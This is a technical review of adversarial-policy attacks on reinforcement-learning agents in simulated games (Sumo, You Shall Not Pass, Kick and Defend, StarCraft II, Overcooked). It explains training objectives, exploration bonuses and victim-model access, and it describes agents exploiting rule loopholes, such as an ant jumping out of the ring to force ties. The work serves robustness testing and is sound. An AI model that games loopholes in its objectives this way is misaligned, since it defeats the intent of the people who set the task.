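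Training against a fixed victim is meant to approximate a best response, the strategy that does as well as possible against that victim. A best response can't do worse than an existing opponent, so these results show that PPO failed to find one for victims 2 and 3.

Sumo is symmetric, so a wrestler playing an equilibrium strategy would not lose more games than it wins against any opponent. The median victim loses 71 per cent of its games to a normal opponent. Matches between OpenAI's own agents therefore show, without any attack, that it is far from equilibrium. The attack adds something new only where the adversary does better against the victim than the best normal opponent does, as happens in You Shall Not Pass, in Kick and Defend against most victims, and in Sumo against victim 1.

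The attack does poorly in Sumo Ants. Safe RL Team's adversaries were generally less successful than the originals but followed the same broad pattern, and they couldn't beat any of the ant victims. Their ant adversary barely moves and seems to stall its opponent, which doesn't help when a tie counts as a loss. The attack could be doing poorly because ants are hard to topple, because an ant adversary controls fewer of the numbers in the victim's observation, or because the training failed. A low win rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

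### How training fails and what the learning curve shows

A learning curve plots the adversary's win rate against training timesteps. It is the best way to tell a robust victim from a bad training run. Gleave and colleagues draw the median of the five seeds as a line and shade the range between the lowest and highest. Horizontal lines mark the win rates of other opponents, including the best normal one. Each point averages the last 100,000 timesteps, or about six batches, and this averaging can blur a sudden jump or hide a brief collapse.

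The most basic failure is a win rate that stays near zero. If the adversary loses every game, the value function learns to predict a loss from every position. Because those predictions are correct, the advantages are close to zero, and PPO gets almost no signal about which actions to make more or less likely. The adversary can start learning only once it wins a game by accident.

How soon that happens depends on the game. An opponent that moves at random wins 30 to 50 per cent of the time in Kick and Defend but less than 1 per cent in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. A new goalie therefore has wins to learn from right away, while a new blocker has almost none. If a beginner wins one game in 200 and a batch contains 80 games, only about a third of the batches will include a win. If it wins one game in 2,000, only about one batch in 25 will. With odds like these, the learning curve can stay flat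 for a long time and still rise later. A curve that stays flat to the end is very little evidence about the victim, because the adversary may never have had enough wins to learn from.

The shaded area is wide when some seeds are unlucky. The seed determines the initial weights and the random choices during training, so it affects which accidental wins the adversary finds. A low median with a high upper edge means that most runs missed a weakness that at least one run found, and the attacker can keep the successful run. If one run in three succeeds, five runs have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. If only one in ten succeeds, the chance drops to 41 per cent, so a tester who tried only five runs would more often than not miss a weakness that the method can find.

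The edges of the shaded area mark the highest and lowest win rates at each point in training. Each edge may combine results from different seeds, so it shouldn't be read as the best or worst run. A smooth upper edge could come from several runs that each did well for a while and then collapsed. A tester needs to plot the five runs separately to see this.

In a game that penalizes falling, the adversary's win rate tends to rise and then level off too low. In Sumo, the adversary first has to learn not to fall over, which it can do by kneeling stably. Many changes that might disturb the victim more would also risk unbalancing the adversary, so PPO moves the policy away from them. The resulting win rate may be respectable, but it is lower than the normal opponent's, as it was against victims 2 and 3. Once the win rate has leveled off this way, longer training is unlikely to help much.

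Readers can interpret such a plateau by comparing it with the horizontal line for the best normal opponent. If the curve levels off below the line, training got stuck, because a better strategy certainly exists. If it levels off above the line, the attacker has found a real weakness but can't tell whether there is a worse one. An attack that starts from the normal opponent also produces a flat curve, but at the height of the line. Someone who had tried only that attack might have concluded that the runner was about as robust as its 53 per cent success rate suggested.

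Weights & Biases published curves from one rerun in each game. The adversary seemed to settle on a strategy more clearly in Sumo Humans than in Sumo Ants, and it did better as a goalie than as a blocker. This agrees with the original results, but each game was run with only one seed, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the games was luck.

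## Attack objectives that use the victim's reward or actions

In the Berkeley attack, the adversary's reward depends on who won and doesn't reflect how its moves affected the victim. Wu and colleagues argue that this is why plain PPO often does badly, since it is a general learning algorithm with nothing to direct its search towards the opponent's weaknesses. Two papers from 2021, which share three authors at Pennsylvania State University, keep PPO but change what it maximizes. Wu and colleagues reward the adversary for changing the victim's actions, and Guo and colleagues reward it for reducing the victim's reward.

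### Rewarding a change in the victim's action

A victim trained by self-play usually takes something close to the best action for what it observes. If an opponent's small movement makes it do something very different, the new action is probably worse. Wu and colleagues turn this idea into a term that they add to PPO's objective:

$$L_{\text{ad}}=\lVert \hat a_\nu-a_\nu\rVert_1-\lVert \hat o_\nu-o_\nu\rVert_1$$

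Here o and a are the victim's observation and action at the next timestep of a recorded game. The hats mark what these would have been if the adversary had acted differently one timestep earlier. Each pair of bars denotes the sum of the absolute differences over all entries.

If twisting an arm would change the victim's observation by 0.2 in total and its action by 1.5, the term is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A lunge that changes the observation by 3 and the action by 2 scores 2 − 3 = −1, even though it changes the victim's action more. Attacks that alter the victim's inputs are also designed to get large effects from small changes, but here the adversary has to produce the change by moving its body.

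The weakness of this approach is that changing the victim's actions can also help the victim. For example, a runner that is about to fall may stay upright if it acts differently. The attack therefore keeps PPO's usual objective alongside the new term, so the adversary still learns from who wins.

### Predicting what the victim would have done

A recorded game contains only one version of each moment. To work out the other version, the attacker trains two neural networks. H predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions, and F predicts the victim's action from its observation:

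$$\hat o_\nu=H(o_\nu^{(t)},a_\nu^{(t)},\hat a_\alpha^{(t)}),\qquad \hat a_\nu=F(\hat o_\nu)$$

In You Shall Not Pass, H takes 414 numbers as input, consisting of the 380 entries of the victim's observation and 17 joint forces for each robot. F maps the same 380 entries to 17 joint forces, and its hidden layers are half as wide as the victim's.

In each round of training, the adversary plays a batch of games, the attacker updates H and F on the recordings, and only then does the adversary's policy change. The loss for F ignores errors below a tolerance ε and squares whatever exceeds it:

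$$L_F=\left\lVert\left(\lvert F(o_\nu)-a_\nu\rvert-\varepsilon\right)^{+}\right\rVert_2^2$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. H has the same kind of loss. This loss concentrates training on the entries with the largest errors, and Wu and colleagues report that it worked better than averaging over all entries.

The predictions are approximate in two ways. H is trained on games played by the old policy but has to predict what happens under the new one. The paper defends this on the grounds that PPO changes the policy only slightly in each round. Both networks also give a single prediction, although the victim may choose its actions at random. To test whether the errors in F mattered, the group replaced F with the victim's real policy network. The adversary's win rate stayed about the same, so an attacker using this method gains little from having the victim's weights.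 The test didn't cover errors in H.

### Choosing when the change should count

The victim's actions depend on its opponent more at some points in a game than at others. A runner may act mostly on the blocker's position at one moment and on its own balance at another, when the adversary can do little to affect its actions. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply the new term by a weight λ that changes at every timestep (it is unrelated to the λ in PPO's advantage estimation).

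They calculate the weight with gradient saliency, a technique for estimating which inputs a network's output depends on. The gradient of F shows how strongly each entry of the observation affects each of the predicted forces. Summing over the forces gives one importance score per entry, and together these form a vector g. A mask M then keeps the scores of the entries that describe the adversary and sets the rest to zero. The last step multiplies the observation by what remains, feeds the result to F and compares the two predictions:

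$$I=\left\lVert F(o_\nu)-F\big(o_\nu\odot g\odot M\big)\right\rVert_\infty,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+I}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the bars now take the largest difference in any single force. If the adversary's entries are nearly enough on their own to reproduce the victim's predicted action, I is small and λ is close to 1. If the victim is acting on something else, removing everything else changes the prediction a great deal, so I is large and λ is small. An I of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.91, while an I of 3 gives 0.25. (The method also normalizes the weights to lie between 0 and 1.)

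The full objective is PPO's objective plus λ times the new term. The weight is a rough measure, because most entries in F's second input are zeros and F was never trained on such observations.

### How much the action term helps

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on You Shall Not Pass and on a simulated version of Pong, for which they trained their own victim by self-play. The adversary won about 60 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with about 50 per cent for plain PPO, and 100 per cent in Pong, compared with 90 per cent. These figures are averages over eight runs, which at least partly explains why plain PPO's 50 per cent is so far below the 86 per cent won by the best Berkeley adversary.

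The new adversary also trained faster, reaching a 50 per cent win rate in You Shall Not Pass after about 11 million timesteps, compared with about 20 million for plain PPO. Its results varied less between runs, which matters to an attacker who can do only one or two.

The group then changed the weight to find out where the gain came from.

| Attack on the runner in You Shall Not Pass | Average win rate |
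|---|---|
| Plain PPO | About 50% |
| Action term with a constant weight (0.01, 0.05 or 0.08) | About 50% |
| Action term with a weight from random importance scores | About 40% |
| Action term with a weight from gradient saliency | About 60% |

Rewarding changes in the victim's action with a constant weight achieves nothing. The benefit seems to come from applying the reward at the right moments. But the constants were all small, while the saliency weights can go up to 1, so some of the gain could come from the larger weights. The random scores are a better control because they go through the same formula. The adversary trained with them did worse than plain PPO, which suggests that a large weight at the wrong time does harm.

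The choice of saliency technique made no difference, as three versions all gave about 60 per cent. The distance measure mattered more, since the attack on the runner did worse than plain PPO when it used Euclidean distance. In Pong, however, where an observation has only 13 entries, Euclidean distance worked as well as the original measure.

Wu and colleagues also doubled, tripled and quadrupled the penalty for changing the victim's observation, with negligible effect. They don't report a run without the penalty, so we can't tell whether looking for small changes in the observation helps, or whether any change in the victim's action would have worked as well.

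### Maximizing the difference between two values

Guo and colleagues object instead that the Berkeley attack relies on the game being zero-sum, which most real games are not. Designers may penalize both players for a tie, or reward players during the game for collecting resources or moving well. An adversary can then raise its own score without affecting the victim.

Their attack maximizes the adversary's expected reward minus the victim's:

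$$J=V^{\alpha}_{\pi}(s)-V^{\nu}_{\pi}(s)$$

Because the victim's policy is fixed, both players' values depend only on the adversary's policy π. The attacker trains two value networks, one for each player's reward, and both take the adversary's observation as input. Each of the adversary's actions has two advantages, A^α for the adversary's reward and A^ν for the victim's.

An update based on old games could still go wrong, because the new policy may lead to states that the old one rarely visited. Guo and colleagues deal with this by extending a proof from trust region policy optimization, the algorithm from which PPO developed. It begins with an exact formula for how a new policy π′ changes the victim's value:

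$$V^{\nu}_{\pi'}(s)-V^{\nu}_{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t A^{\nu}_{\pi}(s_t,a^{\alpha}_t)\right]$$

The attacker can't evaluate the right-hand side before trying the new policy, because the average runs over the states that π′ visits. The proof therefore substitutes the states that the old policy visits, which gives an estimate L^ν of the victim's new value. The estimate can be wrong only to the extent that the two policies differ. If D is the largest KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between them in any state, then

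$$V^{\nu}_{\pi'}\le L^{\nu}_{\pi}(\pi')+C_{\nu}D,\qquad V^{\alpha}_{\pi'}\ge L^{\alpha}_{\pi}(\pi')-C_{\alpha}D,\qquad C_i=\frac{4\gamma\max\lvert A^{i}_{\pi}\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives a lower bound on the quantity the attacker cares about:

$$V^{\alpha}_{\pi'}-V^{\nu}_{\pi'}\ \ge\ L^{\alpha}_{\pi}(\pi')-L^{\nu}_{\pi}(\pi')-(C_{\alpha}+C_{\nu})D\ =\ M_{\pi}(\pi')$$

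If the policy doesn't change, D is zero and the bound equals the true difference. An update that raises M therefore can't lower the true difference:

$$V^{\alpha}_{\pi'}-V^{\nu}_{\pi'}\ \ge\ M_{\pi}(\pi')\ \ge\ M_{\pi}(\pi)\ =\ V^{\alpha}_{\pi}-V^{\nu}_{\pi}$$

This is the monotonic improvement the paper claims. The paper prints the constant as the first C minus the second, but they should be added, because uncertainty about each value weakens the bound. The error doesn't affect the attack, which never uses the constant. With γ at 0.99, each C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, and a penalty that large would allow only tiny changes to the policy.

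The algorithm instead limits its steps by clipping, as PPO does:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A^{\alpha},\operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A^{\alpha}\right)-\min\left(\rho A^{\nu},\operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A^{\nu}\right)\right]$$

Here ρ is PPO's probability ratio. Clipping doesn't preserve the guarantee. The second minimum, as printed, also uses the more optimistic estimate of the adversary's gain, where PPO would use the more pessimistic one. With ε at 0.2, suppose an action has become 50 per cent more likely. If the action loses the victim 1 point, the adversary is credited with 1.5, whereas PPO would limit the credit to 1.2. If it gains the victim 1 point, the adversary's penalty is limited to 1.2, whereas under PPO it would be 1.5.

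The evidence that the form of the objective matters is therefore experimental. When Guo and colleagues replaced the victim's term with the direct output of a value network, the win rate fell in all five of their games and was lower than plain PPO's in all but You Shall Not Pass. They attribute this to the missing guarantee, although their own clipped version doesn't strictly have one either.

The second value network makes training slower. On the same server, the attack took 20 hours in You Shall Not Pass and 32 in Kick and Defend, compared with 16 and 23 for plain PPO.

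In a strictly zero-sum game, all this extra work achieves nothing. The victim's reward is then the adversary's with the sign reversed, so

$$V^{\nu}_{\pi}=-V^{\alpha}_{\pi}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad J=2V^{\alpha}_{\pi}$$

As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, doubling every score doesn't change which policy scores highest. Any advantage must therefore come from the ways a game departs from zero-sum.

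### Why the ant jumps out of the ring

Sumo is not zero-sum when a match ends in a tie. In OpenAI's version, a player gains 1,000 points for a win and loses 1,000 for a loss or a tie. Divided by 1,000, the payoffs are 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or −1 for each player in a tie.

| Result | Adversary's payoff | Victim's payoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary wins | +1 | −1 | +2 |
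| Tie | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Adversary loses | −1 | +1 | −2 |

To an adversary trained with plain PPO, a tie is as bad as a loss. Under the difference objective, a tie scores 0 and a loss −2. If the adversary wins a share p of its games, loses a share q and ties the rest, its average scores (leaving out discounting) are

$$\text{plain PPO: }2p-1\qquad\qquad\text{difference: }2(p-q)$$

Plain PPO thus maximizes only the win rate, whereas the difference objective maximizes wins minus losses. For example, an adversary might have to choose between fighting, which wins 10 per cent of games and loses the rest, and forcing a tie every time. Under plain PPO, fighting scores −0.8 and tying −1, so the adversary should fight. Under the difference objective, fighting scores −1.6 and tying 0, so it should tie unless it expects to win more often than it loses.

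An adversary can easily force a tie in Sumo Ants, because Guo and colleagues kept OpenAI's rule that a fall before any contact is a tie. Their new adversary learned to jump out of the ring, while the one trained with plain PPO stood still.

In one set of games, the jumping ant, trained with the new attack, won 14 per cent, tied 71 per cent and lost 15 per cent, so it rarely beat the victim but usually avoided losing. The ant trained with plain PPO won 9 per cent, tied 34 per cent and lost 57 per cent. The two ants score similarly on the measure that plain PPO maximizes (−0.72 and −0.82) but very differently on the difference objective (−0.02 and −0.96).

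The trick would not have worked under the changed rule that Gleave and colleagues used, because jumping out would have lost the game and scored −2. The two papers therefore used different versions of Sumo Ants, and the later paper's high non-loss rate (about 88 per cent) doesn't show that its attack would have beaten the ants that resisted the earlier attack.

Guo and colleagues call this exploiting the game's unfairness, but "loophole" seems a better word because the rule treats both players alike. It also depends little on the particular victim. The adversary's non-loss rate was 89 per cent against the victim and 88 per cent against an ant it had never trained against. Blinding the victim to its opponent also made almost no difference in Sumo Ants. In You Shall Not Pass, where the attack does target a particular network, switching to a different runner cut the rate from 89 per cent to 60.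 A developer would want to know about such a loophole, but changing the rules would be a better fix than retraining the victim, which is unlikely to help much.

### Where the other gains come from

The attack also did better than plain PPO in the humanoid games. Averaged over six runs, its win rate was 8 percentage points higher in Kick and Defend, 15 in Sumo Humans and 24 in You Shall Not Pass.

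The payoffs may explain the last of these. Guo and colleagues describe the rules with OpenAI's standing bonus, so a blocker that stops the runner gets 1,000 points if it is standing and 0 if it is on the ground, while the runner gets −1,000 either way. A blocker that loses gets −1,000. If the blocker maximizes its own reward, winning from the ground therefore improves on losing by half as much as winning on its feet does (1,000 points against 2,000). Under the difference objective, a standing win, a win from the ground and a loss score 2,000, 1,000 and −2,000, so winning from the ground improves on losing by three-quarters as much (3,000 against 4,000). If the adversaries trained on these payoffs, the new objective made lying down more attractive, which may account for some of the 24 points.

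By far the largest gain was in StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players collect resources, build armies and try to destroy each other. The new adversary won 98 per cent of its games, while the one trained with plain PPO won 31 per cent. These are the highest averages reached during training. When the runs are compared one by one, the average gap is smaller, at 57 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues trained the victim themselves with PPO. It won more than 94 per cent of games against each of the game's built-in rule-based bots, but it played on a small practice map because training on a full-sized one would have required thousands of processors. We can't infer much from the result about agents that can compete with professional players.

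StarCraft II is much further from zero-sum than the robot games. A player receives 1, 0 or −1 for the result, plus rewards for killing enemies and gathering resources. An adversary trained with plain PPO can therefore earn a high reward without stopping the victim from building an army.

The attacker probably does not need the victim's reward to solve this problem, though. In a further test, Guo and colleagues removed the rewards for kills and resources, which made the game zero-sum. Plain PPO then did about as well as the new attack, with win rates of around 98 per cent. PPO's 31 per cent win rate with those rewards included was therefore mostly due to training on a reward for things other than winning. An attacker can choose a different reward, and Gleave and colleagues had already used only the final result.

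The new objective does speed up training in StarCraft II. It can use the extra rewards without causing the adversary to learn the wrong behavior from them, and training converged after about 0.8 million iterations with them, compared with 1.6 million without.

Guo and colleagues didn't repeat this test in the robot games. They say an agent can't learn to stand or run there without intermediate rewards. But the Berkeley adversaries had learned to win without those rewards, some without ever standing up, so the test seems possible and worth running.

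The paper's supplement also contains an objection, apparently from a reviewer, that a truly adversarial baseline would minimize the victim's reward and ignore the adversary's own. In the two Sumo games, this baseline did about as well as the full objective at stopping the victim from winning. In StarCraft II, it never won or tied a game. The players start in different corners of the map, and the victim already has an army by the time an adversary that hasn't built up its own forces arrives.

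### Adversaries that sabotage themselves

The supplement also gives the example of a self-driving car that is trained only to harm another car and might crash into it without regard for its own safety. This is a general problem when two agents share interests. If a crash lowers both cars' rewards by the same amount, training on the difference between their rewards doesn't help, because a crash and a safe journey both score 0. In a fully cooperative game, where the partners share a single reward, the difference is always 0, so the adversary has nothing to learn from.

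In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) study attackers that minimize the victim's reward in cooperative games. They call the result self-sabotage, because the training objective makes the adversary act against its own interests in the game. In Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for the dishes they serve, some agents trained with adversarial objectives stood in front of the plates. Nobody can serve a meal with such a partner, so the victim's low score reveals no flaw in its policy, and training against that partner would teach it nothing.

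Their remedy is to allow only adversaries that would be sensible partners for somebody. The adversary's policy must be a best response to at least one policy π′ that its partner might have played:

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U_\nu(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\alpha\in\operatorname{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some }\pi'$$

U is a player's expected reward and BR is the set of best responses. The paper illustrates the constraint with a game in which the victim chooses A or B and its partner has an action E that gives both players −1 whatever the victim does. An unrestricted adversary always plays E. The constraint rules out E because it is never a best response. Against a victim that always plays A, the constrained adversary instead plays D, the best response to B. The victim can learn from this adversary, because mixing A and B equally guarantees it an average reward of 0.5 against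 any rational partner.

The constraint has no effect in a zero-sum game, because the policy that minimizes the victim's reward also maximizes the adversary's and is therefore already a best response to the victim. The jumping ant is a borderline case. It is penalized as much for a tie as for a loss, so without discounting, jumping is a best response only to an opponent it has no chance of beating.

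No practical algorithm can check the constraint against every possible partner. Rational policy gradient approximates it by adding a third agent, called a manipulator. In the variant for attacking a fixed victim, the adversary trains to maximize its own reward in a separate copy of the game, where the manipulator takes the victim's place. The manipulator's own goal is to make the adversary bad for the real victim:

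$$\text{adversary: }\max_{\pi_\alpha}U_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_M)\qquad\qquad\text{manipulator: }\min_{\pi_M}U_\nu(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$$

The manipulator can influence the victim's reward only through what the adversary learns. In each round, the algorithm copies the adversary and trains the copy against the manipulator for one or more learning steps. It then pairs the updated copy with the victim and calculates how the manipulator should have played for those steps to leave the victim with less reward. This requires differentiating through the adversary's learning, which takes a lot of computation. After updating the manipulator, the algorithm lets the real adversary take an ordinary learning step. It discards the manipulator when training ends.

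The adversary might do badly with the victim merely because the two have never played together. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues mix in some games with the real victim, in which the adversary also tries to earn reward, but give these games only a small weight.

The attack reduced an Overcooked agent's score from 240, when it played with a copy of itself, to 4.6, when it played with the adversary. The victim had learned a convention in which two cooks pass each other clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise. Anticlockwise is also a good convention, and a person might well follow it, so the failure is a real weakness in the victim.

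A second experiment used a game in which partners earn points for collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other. In the ordinary attack, the adversarial partner refused to collect coins, which reduced every victim's reward to zero, even for victims trained to cope with varied partners. The rationality constraint rules out this sabotage, and under it the attack barely affected a victim trained by self-play, whose reward was 0.98 in training and 0.96 under attack. A related attack from the same paper searches for partners with whom the victim does badly but another agent does well. It reduced the same victim's reward to 0.16, which shows that a search under the rationality constraint can miss a serious weakness.

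## Better exploration, models of the victim and access to its network

Even with a better objective, an adversary that rarely wins has little to learn from, and the randomness in plain PPO mostly produces small changes to its current behavior. Researchers have tried to speed up the adversary's search for a winning strategy by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states and by giving it more information about the victim.

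### Rewarding unfamiliar states

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, add an exploration bonus to the adversary's usual goal:

$$J=J_{\text{AP}}+\tau J_I$$

The usual objective, J_AP, is the average score over games, where each game scores −1 if the victim succeeds and 0 if it fails. J_I rewards exploration, and τ sets its weight. The group designed four versions of J_I.

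| Bonus | What it rewards | Formula for J_I |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | Spreading the latest games evenly over the possible states | $-\sum_s d\ln d$ |
| Policy coverage | Reaching states that were rare in all games so far | $-\sum_s \rho\ln\rho$ |
| Risk | Bringing the victim close to a chosen state, such as its starting position | $-\sum_s d\,\lVert s_\nu-s^{*}_\nu\rVert$ |
| Divergence | Acting differently from the adversary's own earlier policies | $\sum_s d\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\alpha,\pi_m)$ |

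Here d is how often the current policy visits a state, and ρ is the sum of these frequencies over all policies so far. s*_ν is the state chosen for the victim, and π_m is an extra network that imitates the adversary's past behaviour.

A simulated humanoid almost never returns to exactly the same state, so counting visits doesn't work. Zheng and colleagues instead measure the distance from a state to its K-th nearest neighbour among the recorded states, and treat a large distance as a sign that visits there are rare. The bonus at each timestep is the derivative of J_I. For policy coverage, this gives

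$$\rho(s)\approx\frac{1}{\lVert s-s_K\rVert}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_I(s)=-\ln\rho(s)-1\approx\ln\lVert s-s_K\rVert-1$$

where s_K is the neighbour. Doubling the distance adds about 0.69 to the bonus, whether the state was already unusual or not.

In a two-player game, the bonus can apply to the adversary's states, the victim's states or a mixture:

$$J_I=(1-\xi)\,J_I^{\text{adversary}}+\xi\,J_I^{\text{victim}}$$

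A blocker can earn the first part by waving its arms in a new way, but it has to make the runner do something new, such as stumble, to earn the second.

Policy coverage raised the win rate in You Shall Not Pass to 83.91 per cent, compared with 59.64 per cent for plain PPO. In Kick and Defend it reached 56.96 per cent, compared with 47.02. With ξ at 0, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell back to about 60 per cent, so the gain seems to come from pushing the victim into new states. (Zheng and colleagues credit the adversary's part of the bonus instead, but in their formula that is the only part left when ξ is 0.)

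The blocker trained with plain PPO collapsed on the ground, while the one trained with the bonus moved to intercept the runner and made it fall. Some of the extra wins may therefore come from ordinary skill at blocking. The attack is still stronger, but a developer looking for strange failures in the runner's network would learn less from it.

The bonus can also distract the adversary from winning. To limit this, Zheng and colleagues adjust its weight after each update:

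$$\tau_k=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_k},\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\ \lambda_k-\eta\,\big(J_{\text{AP},k+1}-J_{\text{AP},k}\big)\right)$$

Since λ starts at 0 and can't go below it, it equals η times the gap between the adversary's best score so far and its current one. With η at 10, the bonus has a weight of 0.67 when the adversary's win rate is 5 percentage points below its best, and 0.33 when it is 20 points below. Under this formula, the bonus returns to full weight whenever the adversary matches its best result, so an adversary that improves steadily keeps exploring throughout training, although Zheng and colleagues describe the schedule as a shift from exploring early in training to exploiting later.

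It is hard to predict which bonus will work best. Zheng and colleagues also tested all four on nine tasks, each with a single simulated robot, where the attacker altered the robot's inputs and the reward depended only on reaching a goal. Policy coverage did best on average, cutting the victims' mean score from 0.97 to 0.28, compared with 0.40 for an attack without a bonus. The risk bonus left the mean score at 0.56, but it was the only one that reliably stopped a two-legged walker. It had no effect on a robot called HalfCheetah, while policy coverage cut that robot's score from 0.98 to 0.04. They recommend starting with policy coverage and then trying the others one at a time, because combined bonuses may conflict.

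Policy coverage needs a second value network for the bonus and a record of past states. In these games the full state has 378 numbers for each player, so storing 20 million timesteps would take about 60 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. An attacker could store only a sample but would get a rougher estimate. The attacker also has to see the victim's state, which is easy in a simulator but may not be in a live match.

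Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, use a model of the victim to guide exploration. They train a surrogate network to estimate the victim's value function and compute a curiosity bonus from the activations in its hidden layer. Curiosity bonuses usually reward states where a prediction network makes large errors, which suggest that it was trained on few similar states. Basing the bonus on a value network should favour states that are new in ways that affect the victim's chances. An arm at an odd angle, for example, should earn little bonus if it makes no difference to the victim.

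Gong and colleagues report that their attack performs as well as or better than earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues quote a win rate of 76 per cent for it in You Shall Not Pass, but leave it out of their own comparison because they say it needs the victim's value function. That conflicts with Gong and colleagues' description of a surrogate for a black-box victim. The disagreement may be about training the surrogate, which requires some measure of how well the victim is doing.

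### Predicting the victim's next move

The attack by Wu and colleagues already included a network that predicted the victim's actions, but used it only to calculate the adversary's objective. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, give the prediction to the adversary as an input:

$$a_\alpha\sim\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s,\tilde a_\nu),\qquad \tilde a_\nu\sim\tilde\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

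The tilde marks the imitator, a network that learns to act like the victim. It learns through generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator D, tries to tell the imitator's actions from the real victim's. Leaving out a term for the imitator's randomness, the objective is

$$\max_{\tilde\pi_\nu}\ \min_{D}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi_\nu}\Big[\sum_t\log D(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\nu}\Big[\sum_t\log\big(1-D(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

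The discriminator learns to score the victim's actions near 1 and the imitator's near 0, and the imitator learns to earn high scores. To do this, the imitator has to play its own games against the adversary, so the attack requires more games.

Because there are few games to imitate early in training, Bui and colleagues tried an enhanced imitator that also learns to reduce the adversary's reward. Its own reward at each timestep is log D minus the adversary's reward, so it predicts the moves of a somewhat better player than the real victim.

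The adversary itself trains on the difference between the two players' rewards, as in the attack by Guo and colleagues, so that attack is the right baseline for judging what the imitator adds. These are the win rates over 1,000 games.

| Game | Plain PPO | Reward difference | With imitator | With enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
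| Sumo Humans | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator doubled the win rate in Sumo Humans but did not raise it in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, all three attacks based on the reward difference mostly forced ties, with non-loss rates of about 80 per cent.

An experiment by Bui and colleagues suggests why the humanoid games differ. They replaced the trained adversaries' observations of the victim with zeros. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38 per cent to 1, but that of the adversary trained on the reward difference fell only from 68 to 65. This adversary hardly relies on observing the runner, so predicting the runner's next move is of little use to it.

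In Sumo Humans, the adversary trained with the imitator kneels on both knees and dodges the victim's attacks, so predictions of the victim's next move should help it. When blinded, it still won 69 per cent of its games, down from 73, while the win rate of the adversary without an imitator fell from 36 per cent to 1. But the imitator still received the victim's state and passed on its predictions, so the first adversary was only partly blind. For Kick and Defend, the paper reports the same win rates with and without blinding for all five opponents, which looks like an error.

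The imitator has to learn while the adversary's changing policy alters the situations the victim faces. Bui and colleagues prove that the imitator's loss in performance shrinks as the adversary's policy stabilizes. Like the bounds from Liu and Guo and their colleagues, their bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² and is too loose to give much information about the imitator's predictions partway through training.

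### Reading the victim's network

A tester who has the victim's network can give the adversary the real thing instead of a prediction. Casper and colleagues add a vector m to the adversary's observation at each timestep:

$$a_\alpha\sim\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s,m),\qquad V_\alpha(s)=g(s,m)\approx-V_\nu(s)$$

The vector can contain the victim's action probabilities, its value estimate, the activations in its last hidden layer, or all three. The value estimate could greatly reduce how much the adversary has to learn, because in a zero-sum game the adversary's value function is roughly the victim's with the sign reversed.

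The group tested this in Google Research Football, in which each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 victims for 50 million timesteps each, the first 25 million against a rule-based bot and the rest against another trained agent. Then they trained adversaries for 50 million timesteps and counted net points per game.

The adversaries given the victim's activations did as well after 5 million timesteps as the black-box adversary did after 50 million. They also ended training ahead of it, as did the adversaries given only the victim's action probabilities and value estimate. The paper shows the size of the final advantage only in a graph, but gives p-values of 0.00001 for activations alone, 0.00002 for all of this information together and 0.006 for action probabilities and value. The activations helped most, probably because the victim's network calculates both its actions and its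 value estimate from them.

Rewards were not especially rare in this experiment, since an agent also earned 0.1 points for moving the ball a tenth of the way down the field. The tenfold speedup therefore doesn't show that access helps an adversary that starts with almost no reward. In the second half of training, Casper and colleagues also penalized the victims for acting unpredictably, which may have made them easier to exploit.

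Rewarding the adversary for lowering the victim's value estimate could help more when wins are rare, because the adversary would get feedback at every timestep on whether the victim's prospects were getting worse. Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues tested this in *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In Breakthrough, a board game in which players race to get a piece across the board, an attacker trained with this reward ended with a win rate of about 40 per cent, while one trained on wins and losses stayed near zero. In Havannah, another board game, both won about 40 per cent. The approach relies on the victim's value estimates being accurate, but they can be wrong in the situations where the victim is weakest.

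### Attacks that need no reward signal

The main proposal from Fujimoto and colleagues does without the result of the game and the victim's value function. The attacker's reward is the entropy of the victim's policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the available actions:

$$r_\alpha(s)=H_\nu(s)=-\sum_i\pi_\nu(i\mid s)\ln\pi_\nu(i\mid s)$$

A victim that chooses one of four moves 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.17, compared with 1.39 if it chooses all four equally often. The idea is that a strong player close to winning has only a few good moves and is confident about them, so an attacker that keeps the victim uncertain should also keep it far from winning.

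In the black-box version, the attacker first plays the victim while making its own moves as varied as possible. It records 100,000 moves of ordinary play and a million of the victim's actions, and estimates the entropy in each state by counting. It then learns a policy from these recordings without playing more games.

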